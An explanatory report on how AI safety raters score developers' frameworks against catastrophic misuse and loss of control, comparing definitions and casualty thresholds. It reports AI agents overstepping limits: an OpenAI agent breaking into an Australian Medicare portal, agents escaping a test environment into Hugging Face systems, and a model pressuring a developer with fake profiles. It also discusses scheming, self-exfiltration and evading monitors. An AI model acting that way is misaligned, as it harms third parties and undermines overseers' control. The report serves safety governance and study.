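# Criteria for rating AI developers on preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control

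## Who rates AI developers, and what a rating consists of

AI safety ratings are published assessments of how well AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, guard against severe harm from those models. Raters are most concerned about two dangers. Catastrophic misuse means that people use an AI system to cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user in ways that people cannot correct or stop.

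The raters are outsiders with no legal power over the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes the AI Safety Index, which reached its fourth edition in July 2026. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, scores companies' published policies on catastrophic risk. Zach Stein-Perlman ran a scorecard called AI Lab Watch by himself until September 2025. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung designed a grading rubric in 2024 but did not grade any companies with it.

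All the raters look at what a developer does and promises, as far as outsiders can see it. Much of this public information comes from safety frameworks and model cards.

### Safety frameworks and model cards

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks are based on an if-then rule. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises certain protections if a model has it.

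*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research nonprofit METR, quotes twelve frameworks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model would reach the higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development.

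In a model card, which some companies call a "system card", the developer reports what one particular model can do, where it falls short and what the safety tests found. When a company has made promises about future models in a framework, the model card records what it did with one of those models.

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Also that May, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company without a framework would publish one and would release its risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

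AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, contains the full text. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to say what they would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to assign people and resources to the work and to be open about their progress, except where openness would raise the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments were voluntary, and the companies could let their approaches "evolve" if they explained the changes in public.

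Four more companies later joined the pledge. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows twelve published frameworks. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. California legislators have since built on the pledge with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

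Frameworks also change, sometimes quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from v1.0 in September 2023 to v3.4, and five of them date from 2026. A score therefore applies to only one version of a framework and can go out of date within weeks.

### One criterion, from question to score

A rating has a scope (the companies and documents it covers), a list of criteria, evidence, a scale and weights. SaferAI explains its method in enough detail for a reader to follow one criterion through all of these.

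*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the twelve companies with published frameworks on the basis of those frameworks alone. A good practice that a company reports only in a model card or a research paper earns no credit. The paper's example is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of dangers to look for. Anthropic described doing this in 2022, but if its current framework does not mention the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether the company still does it routinely or tried it and stopped.

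Criterion 2.1.1.1 reads "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks". A risk tolerance is the most risk a company says it will accept. Under the criterion's short checklist, the company must state its tolerance clearly and explicitly for each kind of risk it covers, for example as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons. It may use the same tolerance for several kinds of risk, and it may describe a scenario instead of giving a number.

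A researcher then searches the framework for passages relevant to the checklist and quotes them as evidence. The score is one of seven values: 0% for no mention of the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment, and then 75%, 90% and 100%. The steps are smaller at the bottom and top because Stelling and colleagues think distinguishing "nothing" from "almost nothing" takes more precision than distinguishing between two middling answers.

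A company that writes that it "may consider" a limit on expected deaths from biological misuse will score lower than one that writes "we will", because SaferAI marks down discretionary language. If a company sets a firm limit for biology but leaves out cyberattacks, it has met part of the checklist, and somebody has to decide whether that part is worth 25% or 50%. Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary is not always sharp. To address this, one researcher proposed each score, two others checked it against the other companies' scores, and the group published the quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. They did this 780 times, once for each of 65 criteria at each of twelve companies.

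Finally, SaferAI weights each criterion within its dimension by how important it considers the criterion, and each of the four dimensions makes up a quarter of the total. If a criterion made up a tenth of its dimension, a company that went from 0% to 100% on it would gain 2.5 points overall.

The dimensions follow the order in which a risk manager would work. Risk identification means finding the dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes 2.1.1.1, means deciding how much risk is too much and how to measure it. Risk treatment covers the protections, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

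*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an early account of SaferAI's project, describes an older system that marked companies out of 5. That first round, in 2024, drew on every public document a company had issued. SaferAI later narrowed the scope to frameworks, partly out of fairness, because some companies publish far more than others. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported the release of the 65-criterion version in July 2025.

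### Wider evidence, looser scoring

The Future of Life Institute made nearly the opposite choices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index uses almost any public information relevant to a company's conduct, including model cards, research papers, policies, testimony, news reports, and results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that other groups run. It has 37 criteria, called indicators, in six domains.

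| Domain | Indicators | One thing the graders look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Controlled trials of how far a model increases people's ability to cause harm |
| Current Harms | 9 | Military use of the company's AI |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Whether risk tolerances lead to measurable thresholds |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Controls on models that staff use inside the company |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | The quality of the whistleblowing policy |
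| Information Sharing | 10 | Whether the company discloses the standing instructions it gives its models |

The institute chose nine companies based on their place on a public leaderboard of models in April 2026, their continued investment, and a rule that North America, Europe and Asia must each have at least one company. The nine include Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which the SaferAI study left out because they had no framework to assess.

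Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing, on matters that companies seldom disclose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. The staff then arranged the material by indicator in grading sheets, added notes on the relevant Chinese, European and American rules, and gave the sheets to seven outside experts.

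The procedure then differs from SaferAI's. The experts grade whole domains, from A+ to F, and only those that fit their expertise. Indicators are not scored individually, and the institute fixes no weights within a domain. A reader can therefore look up a given company's evidence on, say, human uplift trials, but not how much it counted towards the grade. The institute also keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. Grading whole domains leaves room for judgment, so an expert who thinks one failure outweighs five successes can grade accordingly.

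The Index has expanded to more companies while using fewer indicators. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), covered six companies on 42 indicators, and the third, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight companies. The institute kept 35 indicators from the third edition for the fourth and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents.

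For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman used public information of all kinds, as the institute does, but scored criteria in percentages and weighted them, as SaferAI does. In July 2025 AI Lab Watch (2025) compared seven companies in seven categories: risk assessment (27% of the total), preventing scheming (21%), boosting safety research (14%), misuse prevention (12%), preparing for extreme security (12%), sharing information about risks (8%) and planning (6%). Scheming here means that a model pretends to share its developer's aims and undermines safety measures to gain power. The weights reflected both how important a category was and how much the available evidence could reveal about it, so a low weight did not necessarily mean that Stein-Perlman thought the subject minor.

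Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, his announcement of the rebuilt site, he wrote that he mostly saw the site as a collection of information. He later wrote on the front page that he had stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

The schemes also borrow from one another. The institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, though the institute's own experts do the grading. Part of its Existential Safety domain uses AI Lab Watch's tracking of published safety research. If the Index and SaferAI both find fault with the same framework, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent investigations.

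*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) also covers only frameworks, but its questions are broader than SaferAI's. It has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them concrete. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders could tell if either is true. These three groups roughly match the three outcomes that the companies promised in Seoul.

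Graders would give a framework a letter from A to F on each criterion. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung set no weights and advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise. They suggest that experts could grade by survey or in a Delphi study, in which they grade, read one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them and may then revise their grades. Alternatively, auditors could grade with access to confidential documents and staff, which none of the three working schemes has had.

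### Who the raters are, and what they believe

None of these raters came to the subject neutral about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and their convictions show in their criteria.

Stein-Perlman, the clearest case, started AI Lab Watch in 2024 without a funder or institution behind him, and wrote on its front page that he was worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe. He argued in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that almost all the risk comes from more powerful future models, and that stopping misuse by customers is much easier than preventing harm from models with aims of their own. His scorecard fits that view, giving 21% of the weight to scheming and 12% to misuse. Someone who feared engineered pandemics more than rogue AI could accept all his findings and still want different weights.

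SaferAI's staff take a risk-management approach. The OECD's page on Siméon Campos, who founded the group, lists him as a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, which write international and European standards. In an appeal on Manifund, a charitable funding platform, the group's leaders sought $300,000 to hire researchers and pay Campos, who was drawing no salary and living on other grants. beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes the ratings site as saying that Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Yoshua Bengio believe AI could contribute to the downfall of societies.

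The 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Campos and others published in 2025, which adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Those industries learned much of what they know from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers may not get the chance, because some of the harms could be irreversible. The borrowed practices look soundest for governance, since a company can appoint an independent auditor without past disasters to learn from. Estimating the probability of an event that has never happened is much harder. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, and then scored it. This is a conflict of interest, even though the study discloses it and readers can check the published reasoning.

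The Future of Life Institute describes itself in the Index as an independent nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It lists no donors in that description. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One of the Index's 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reject that call and still be careful, so the indicator measures agreement with a policy as much as it measures safety.

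The institute picks its graders for expertise and for the absence of conflicts of interest, but some also hold strong views. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has served on the panel since 2024, said when the first edition came out that the current approach to AI may never support the necessary safety guarantees. The experts grade against absolute standards, so a grader who thinks this has reason to mark every company low on controlling future systems. The companies' grades would then depend on the graders' views, though their ranking might not.

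The rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung allows for a similar possibility. They define credibility independently of what the industry currently considers best practice. They suggest that the ideal framework might lean towards not training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe, and that a developer that followed every current recommendation could still fall well short of an A.

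## What counts as catastrophic misuse and as loss of control

Companies, legislators and raters mostly agree that catastrophic misuse and loss of control are among the worst dangers of AI. But they draw the line between the two in different places, and their casualty thresholds for a catastrophe differ by a factor of forty or more. A company that picks a narrow definition or a high threshold has fewer dangers to test for and guard against, and a rater who accepts that choice will judge the company only on those dangers.

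### Sorting harms by intent

At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort severe harms largely by asking who, if anyone, means to cause them. They describe four areas of risk:

- **Misuse.** A user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might have it help attack critical infrastructure.
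- **Misalignment.** The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might give confident answers that survive human checking although it knows they are wrong.
- **Mistakes.** The system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks.** Harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

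Shah and colleagues focus on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary testing and gradual release to keep most mistakes from becoming severe, and they think structural risks require new norms and institutions more than engineering.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by intent because the protections differ. A developer can guard against malicious users by vetting customers, monitoring requests and securing the model against theft. To guard against a misaligned model, it can try to train better behaviour and, in case that fails, limit the model's access and monitor it constantly, as it would an untrusted insider. Shah and colleagues add that their four risk areas are "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave gaps.

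Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. They include a model that picked up an "instinctive" bias in training, and even one trained to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. A rater can therefore call a model's behaviour misaligned without proving that the model had a secret plan. But this breadth makes misalignment harder to distinguish from mistakes, because outsiders can rarely establish what a model knew.

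Misalignment also differs from loss of control. A model can act against its developer's wishes and still be easy to switch off. Loss of control requires that people also be unable to correct or stop it.

The rating schemes only partly follow this division. AI Lab Watch had one category for preventing misuse and another for preventing scheming. SaferAI separates "deployment measures", which stop users from misusing a model, from "assurance processes", which give positive evidence that the model is safe. The Future of Life Institute divides its criteria differently. Its graders consider tests of dangerous capabilities under Risk Assessment and the monitoring and control of models inside the company under Existential Safety.

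### What the law covers

California's Senate Bill 53 contains a more exact definition, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

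- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause describes misuse and the evasion clause describes loss of control. The clause on cyberattacks and crimes can cover either, because it depends on whether a person was supervising the model, not on whether a person wanted the crime. Oddly, this means that if a hacker directs a model step by step through an attack that destroys $5 billion of property, the hacker's oversight puts the attack outside the definition, unless the model also evaded control.

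The legislators excluded harm from lawful activity of the federal government, which removes most American military use. The Future of Life Institute does grade military use, but as a current harm. The legislators also excluded dangerous information that the public can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. So a developer cannot excuse its model because a rival's model gives the same answers.

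The current text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches the three clauses of California's definition. Older summaries can mislead because they describe the original version, whose "critical harm" began at 100 deaths or $1 billion, as in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the replacement in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In both states, a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

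The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, instead names four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both Californian and European rules, uses the same four.

These categories can overlap because two refer to kinds of attack, one to a way of influencing people, and one to a failure of human authority over a model. A model that attacks a power company without orders falls under both cyber offence and loss of control. Harmful manipulation, such as interference in an election, has no counterpart in the California definition, and a successful campaign might not kill anyone or destroy any property. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects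 monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

### How large a harm has to be

All of these definitions need a measure of severity, and many give it as a number. xAI's framework sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The table applies these thresholds to five hypothetical events. Strictly, the thresholds concern the risk of such events, which a company is supposed to manage beforehand.

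| Hypothetical event | California and New York | xAI | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model's expert help, a group builds a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Counts | Too few deaths | Too few casualties |
| The same weapon kills 20 people and seriously injures 300 | Counts | Too few deaths | Too few casualties |
| A model carries out a cyberattack without supervision and destroys $5 billion of property | Counts | Counts | Too little damage |
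| A hacker supervises the model throughout the same attack | Does not count, because a person oversaw it | Counts | Too little damage |
| With a model's expert help, a group engineers a virus that kills 5,000 people | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Some events could meet OpenAI's threshold but not the one in California and New York law. If a model's actions set off a panic that cut stock market value by $300 billion, OpenAI could count the loss as economic damage, but it would not qualify under either state's law. If a model gave expert help with a hundred separate poisonings that killed 30 people each, the 3,000 deaths could also meet OpenAI's threshold, but they would not qualify in either state because they did not arise from a single incident.

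The thresholds also imply different trade-offs between lives and money. xAI's threshold equates one death with $10 million, and California's equates one death or serious injury with $20 million. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's equates one casualty with about $100 million. This makes OpenAI's financial threshold much harder to reach than its casualty threshold, which matters most for cyberattacks, where much of the harm is financial.

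OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety measures also address many smaller harms. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the company's main framework would not class an attack that killed 500 people as severe, even though such an attack would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word.

OpenAI also has a lower threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The company acknowledges there that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A rater comparing OpenAI with xAI therefore has to choose which document to use, because OpenAI's threshold is below xAI's in the Frontier Governance Framework and far above it in the Preparedness Framework. SaferAI faced a similar choice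 with Anthropic, which published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

An earlier draft of SB 53 used a threshold of 100, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, and a later committee analysis gives the final figure as 50. It is not obvious that 50 is better, since no natural boundary lies between the two. A published figure is still useful because outsiders can see when a company raises it. The figure does not set a limit on how probable such a harm may be, which is a question of risk tolerance.

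A harm's size is only part of what makes it catastrophic. Shah and colleagues define severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", without giving a number. Like SaferAI, they think developers cannot wait for accidents to happen and then learn from them. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta choose which risks to track by asking whether each one is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

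Reversibility matters especially for loss of control. If a model copied itself onto outside servers and hid there, it might cause no deaths and almost no financial damage on the first day, yet its developer might never regain control of it. Casualty figures suit misuse better, because an attack with a weapon usually produces victims soon after the failure that allowed it, while the most important failure in a loss of control may come long before any measurable harm.

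### What loss of control can include

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The California definition is based on whether the model evades control. An incident can fit one definition but not the other. If a model slips past a monitoring system and engineers shut it down an hour later, it has evaded control, but people kept the ability to stop it.

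SB 53's reporting rules also use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The clause on deceiving "the frontier developer" is narrow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an Anthropic model, in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, created online profiles and used them to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code, which the developer refused to do. The target was an outsider, not the frontier developer, so the clause would not obviously apply even if a model did the same thing outside a test.

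Raters and companies include different things under the heading.

| What might happen | Who counts it |
|---|---|
| A model deceives its overseers or hides its abilities | OpenAI, AI Lab Watch, and California's reporting rules in some cases |
| A model copies itself or escapes from the company's computers | OpenAI and SaferAI; Cohere expressly leaves out self-replication |
| A model weakens its own safeguards | OpenAI |
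| A model automates AI research | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute |
| People gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back | None of them names it as a separate risk to test for |

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they assessed monitored two to four kinds of risk, usually without explaining why they had left out others. Cohere did explain that it left out autonomy and self-replication because it considered the research immature and the threat models unclear. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas SaferAI suggests (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and machine learning research), but it scored 43% on the criterion, while OpenAI scored 63%. SaferAI singled out OpenAI for dividing autonomy into long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance, self-replication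 and undermining safeguards. The score therefore depends on how finely a company divides a risk as well as on how many risks it names.

Companies have since widened what their frameworks cover. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover misalignment and the use of models inside the company, and that Meta now had provisions on loss of control.

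Automated AI research is the least natural item on the list, because a model that speeds up research exactly as its developer asks has not disobeyed anyone. The danger is indirect. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will build better AI systems, speeding up research further and leaving people very little time to notice and fix new problems. A company can therefore test how well its model does AI research without learning anything about whether the model would follow instructions. A rater who treats this test as covering loss of control in general could give the company credit for a danger it has hardly examined.

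OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control have a related limitation, since they mostly describe what a model can do. At Tier 1, a model completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow situations with heavy prompting. At Tier 2, it roughly matches an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or software reading its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is escaping human control.

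A model could reach Tier 3 and never disobey, while a much weaker one could cause trouble because nobody was watching it. Ability is still worth measuring because it limits how bad a failure could become. OpenAI says these tiers are exploratory, apart from the parts on self-improvement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research priority from the evaluation of systems.

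Gradual loss of control fits the definitions worst. Companies and governments might let AI systems make more and more decisions because the systems are faster and cheaper, until taking the decisions back becomes impractical. No model would have to evade anyone, and no single incident would mark the change. Shah and colleagues include only "active" loss of control under misalignment, so the gradual kind is closest to their structural risks. OpenAI's and Meta's test might cover it in principle, since a slow change can be impossible to remedy, but the change would also have to be measurable.

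### Stolen models, willing users and insiders

Some events involve both a malicious person and an uncontrolled system, and others involve neither. A rater can use these events to decide whether to classify failures by the person's intent, the system's intent or the protection that failed.

The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can lead to misuse or loss of control, depending on who takes them. If spies copy the weights, the developer has lost control of its model in the everyday sense, but the model may obey the spies perfectly. The likely result is misuse, without the safeguards that the developer ran on its own servers. If the model copies out its own weights, the result is loss of control. Shah and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious person to help it escape.

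The security measures overlap heavily in all three situations, so SaferAI groups theft and self-copying under "containment measures". This seems right for scoring a company's defences. Intent matters later, when someone has to predict what the stolen or escaped model will do. California's reporting rules cover theft of weights whoever is behind it, but only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that hasn't yet harmed anyone would not qualify under that clause, even if the thieves planned to build a weapon.

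A user might also deliberately set an autonomous agent loose, for instance by telling it to copy itself to rented servers, earn money and resist being switched off. The user means harm and the agent does what the user wants, so Shah and colleagues would call this misuse. If nobody, including the user, could then stop the agent, it would also meet OpenAI's definition of loss of control. The California clause on evasion covers the control of either the developer or the user, so an agent that obeyed its user could still meet it by evading the developer.

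A rater who filed this case only under misuse would ask whether the model refuses such requests and whether the company notices suspicious customers. Both questions concern the time before the agent starts. The rater would also need to ask whether the company could find and disable the agent later, which is usually a loss-of-control question. Shah and colleagues recommend using protections from both areas in mixed cases, and a rater can likewise use criteria from both.

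An employee secretly using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack counts as ordinary misuse, but filters on the public product would not prevent it. The relevant protections are limits on who can use the model, records of what they do, and rules that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. It is unclear whether it would also cover an employee's misuse of an internal model that follows instructions.

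Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so neither term covers harm that the company's leaders order, such as using a model to seize power. A broader definition of misuse, as mass harm by anyone who uses AI as a tool, would include such harm. SB 53 also expressly covers a developer's own use of its model. A rating of how companies prevent catastrophe needs the broader definition, because the company itself can be the source of the danger.

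### The Medicare breach

The definitions can be tested on a real incident from June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that, during an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to find public information on medical spending. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agent to hack anything.

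Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file, which it then read back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

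OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the breach by August 12. It emailed a public government inbox on September 10. The government's own systems had also failed to detect the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying "our models took actions we did not intend".

Judged by human intent, this was not misuse. The system's intent is harder to judge. The agent moved to a second target after failing at the first, and it exploited a flaw in the server, so the break-in is hard to describe as accidental. Under the broad meaning of "knowingly" that Shah and colleagues adopt, misalignment seems the better label. But the published facts do not show whether the agent represented the break-in as something its developer would forbid. If it did not, the breach was closer to a mistake.

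The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in an internal test, Meta told a model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. That model apparently followed its instructions but got the target wrong, whereas the Medicare agent had instructions to look something up.

Whether OpenAI lost control depends on which part of its own definition one applies. The agent did something nobody had directed, but there is no report that anyone tried and failed to stop it. The clearest failure was in detection, since OpenAI took almost two months to document what had happened. Under the strict standard, which requires that people be unable to correct or stop the system, the breach was more a warning about loss of control than an example of it.

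The legal definitions barely cover the breach. An unsupervised break-in resembles the conduct in California's clause on cyberattacks, but the known damage was nowhere near $1 billion and nobody was hurt. There is also no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. On these facts, the breach would not be a reportable "critical safety incident" in California, or in New York once its law takes effect. European rules have a similar gap. The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines for two kinds of event, security breaches and serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, another case, in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki, fits neither.

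Knowing which protection failed is most useful to a rater. OpenAI ran an agent without the usual safeguards, let it reach live government websites, and did not catch the intrusion as it happened. Rating criteria can cover each of these failures. Better customer screening would not have helped, because no customer was involved.

Yet the breach is also evidence about misuse, because a model that can break into a server on its own initiative could probably do so for a criminal. The same point came up in July 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether the models had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The threshold concerns what a model can do, so it can be met even if nobody ordered the attack. One expert said that the models had met it on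 a plain reading, because they worked independently over a weekend and combined several zero-day exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws). Others could disagree, because the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels".

If a rater has to put the Medicare breach in one category, the choice can change the score. Under AI Lab Watch's weights, losing half the marks for scheming would lower a company's score by 10.5 points, while losing half the marks for misuse would lower it by 6. Using one category would also hide either the weak supervision of internal agents or the model's usefulness to criminals. Counting the breach in both categories avoids this, but may penalise the company twice for one failure unless the rater separates the two findings.

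The best rule for raters is probably to score the protection that failed and record intent separately. This is close to the reasoning of Shah and colleagues, who used intent mainly as a guide to which protections would help. The rule's one serious weakness is that a list of protections can include only those somebody has thought of, and a gradual loss of control might get past all of them. Raters therefore still need definitions of the harms themselves, so they can notice dangers that no company has protections against.

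## How much risk is acceptable: tolerances and thresholds

A casualty threshold defines how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but not how likely a company may allow it to be. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) focused on requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A reader cannot tell whether "non-trivial" means one chance in ten or one in a million. A full risk tolerance specifies both a severity and a probability. SaferAI wants companies to state one and show that their tests and safeguards keep the risk below it.

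### From a tolerance to a safeguard

Stelling and colleagues' example of a tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No test can measure such a chance directly, so the company needs a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, with an estimate for each step.

The company derives two measurable indicators from the risk model. A key risk indicator is a sign of how dangerous the AI system is, usually its score on a test of some ability. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the protections work, such as the share of attempts to trick the system that succeed. Each has a threshold, and if the system reaches the risk threshold, the protections must reach the control threshold. The company must then argue that the risk remaining with those protections in place is below the tolerance. If it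 cannot meet the control threshold, SaferAI expects it to pause.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its model helps someone carry out a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that 20 groups a year will seriously seek such help. They also estimate how a group's chance of success depends on the model's score on a test of how well it guides novices through laboratory work.

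| Model's score | Each group's chance of success with the model's help | Yearly risk from 20 groups without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | At most 1 in 20,000 | At most 1 in 1,000, within the tolerance |
| 30% to 60% | At most 1 in 200 | About 1 in 10, a hundred times the tolerance |

The risk threshold is therefore a score of 30%. If a model scores above that, the safeguards must stop at least 99 of every 100 groups to bring the risk back to 1 in 1,000. A developer that wants a margin for error might set the control threshold at 199 of every 200 groups, which would leave a risk of about 1 in 2,000. A model that scored above 60% would need a second, stricter pair of thresholds.

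The developer would still have to show that its safeguards are that good. It could hire teams to act as attackers, but about 600 independent attempts would all have to fail for it to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 200 succeed. It would also have to count groups rather than requests, because a group that is blocked can ask again in different words. A filter that blocks 199 in 200 dangerous requests will therefore stop a smaller share of groups.

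### What companies have published

None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed has published the whole chain. All twelve scored 0% for stating a tolerance as probability times severity. SaferAI also gives credit for describing a scenario and giving its probability, but only OpenAI, Meta and Magic scored above 0% for this, at 10% each. OpenAI, for instance, quantifies severe harm but doesn't state what probability of that harm it would accept.

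Companies score higher when they can describe their risk tolerances in words. Meta scored 75% for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. It also declines to set criteria for acceptable misalignment risk because it considers its thresholds there exploratory.

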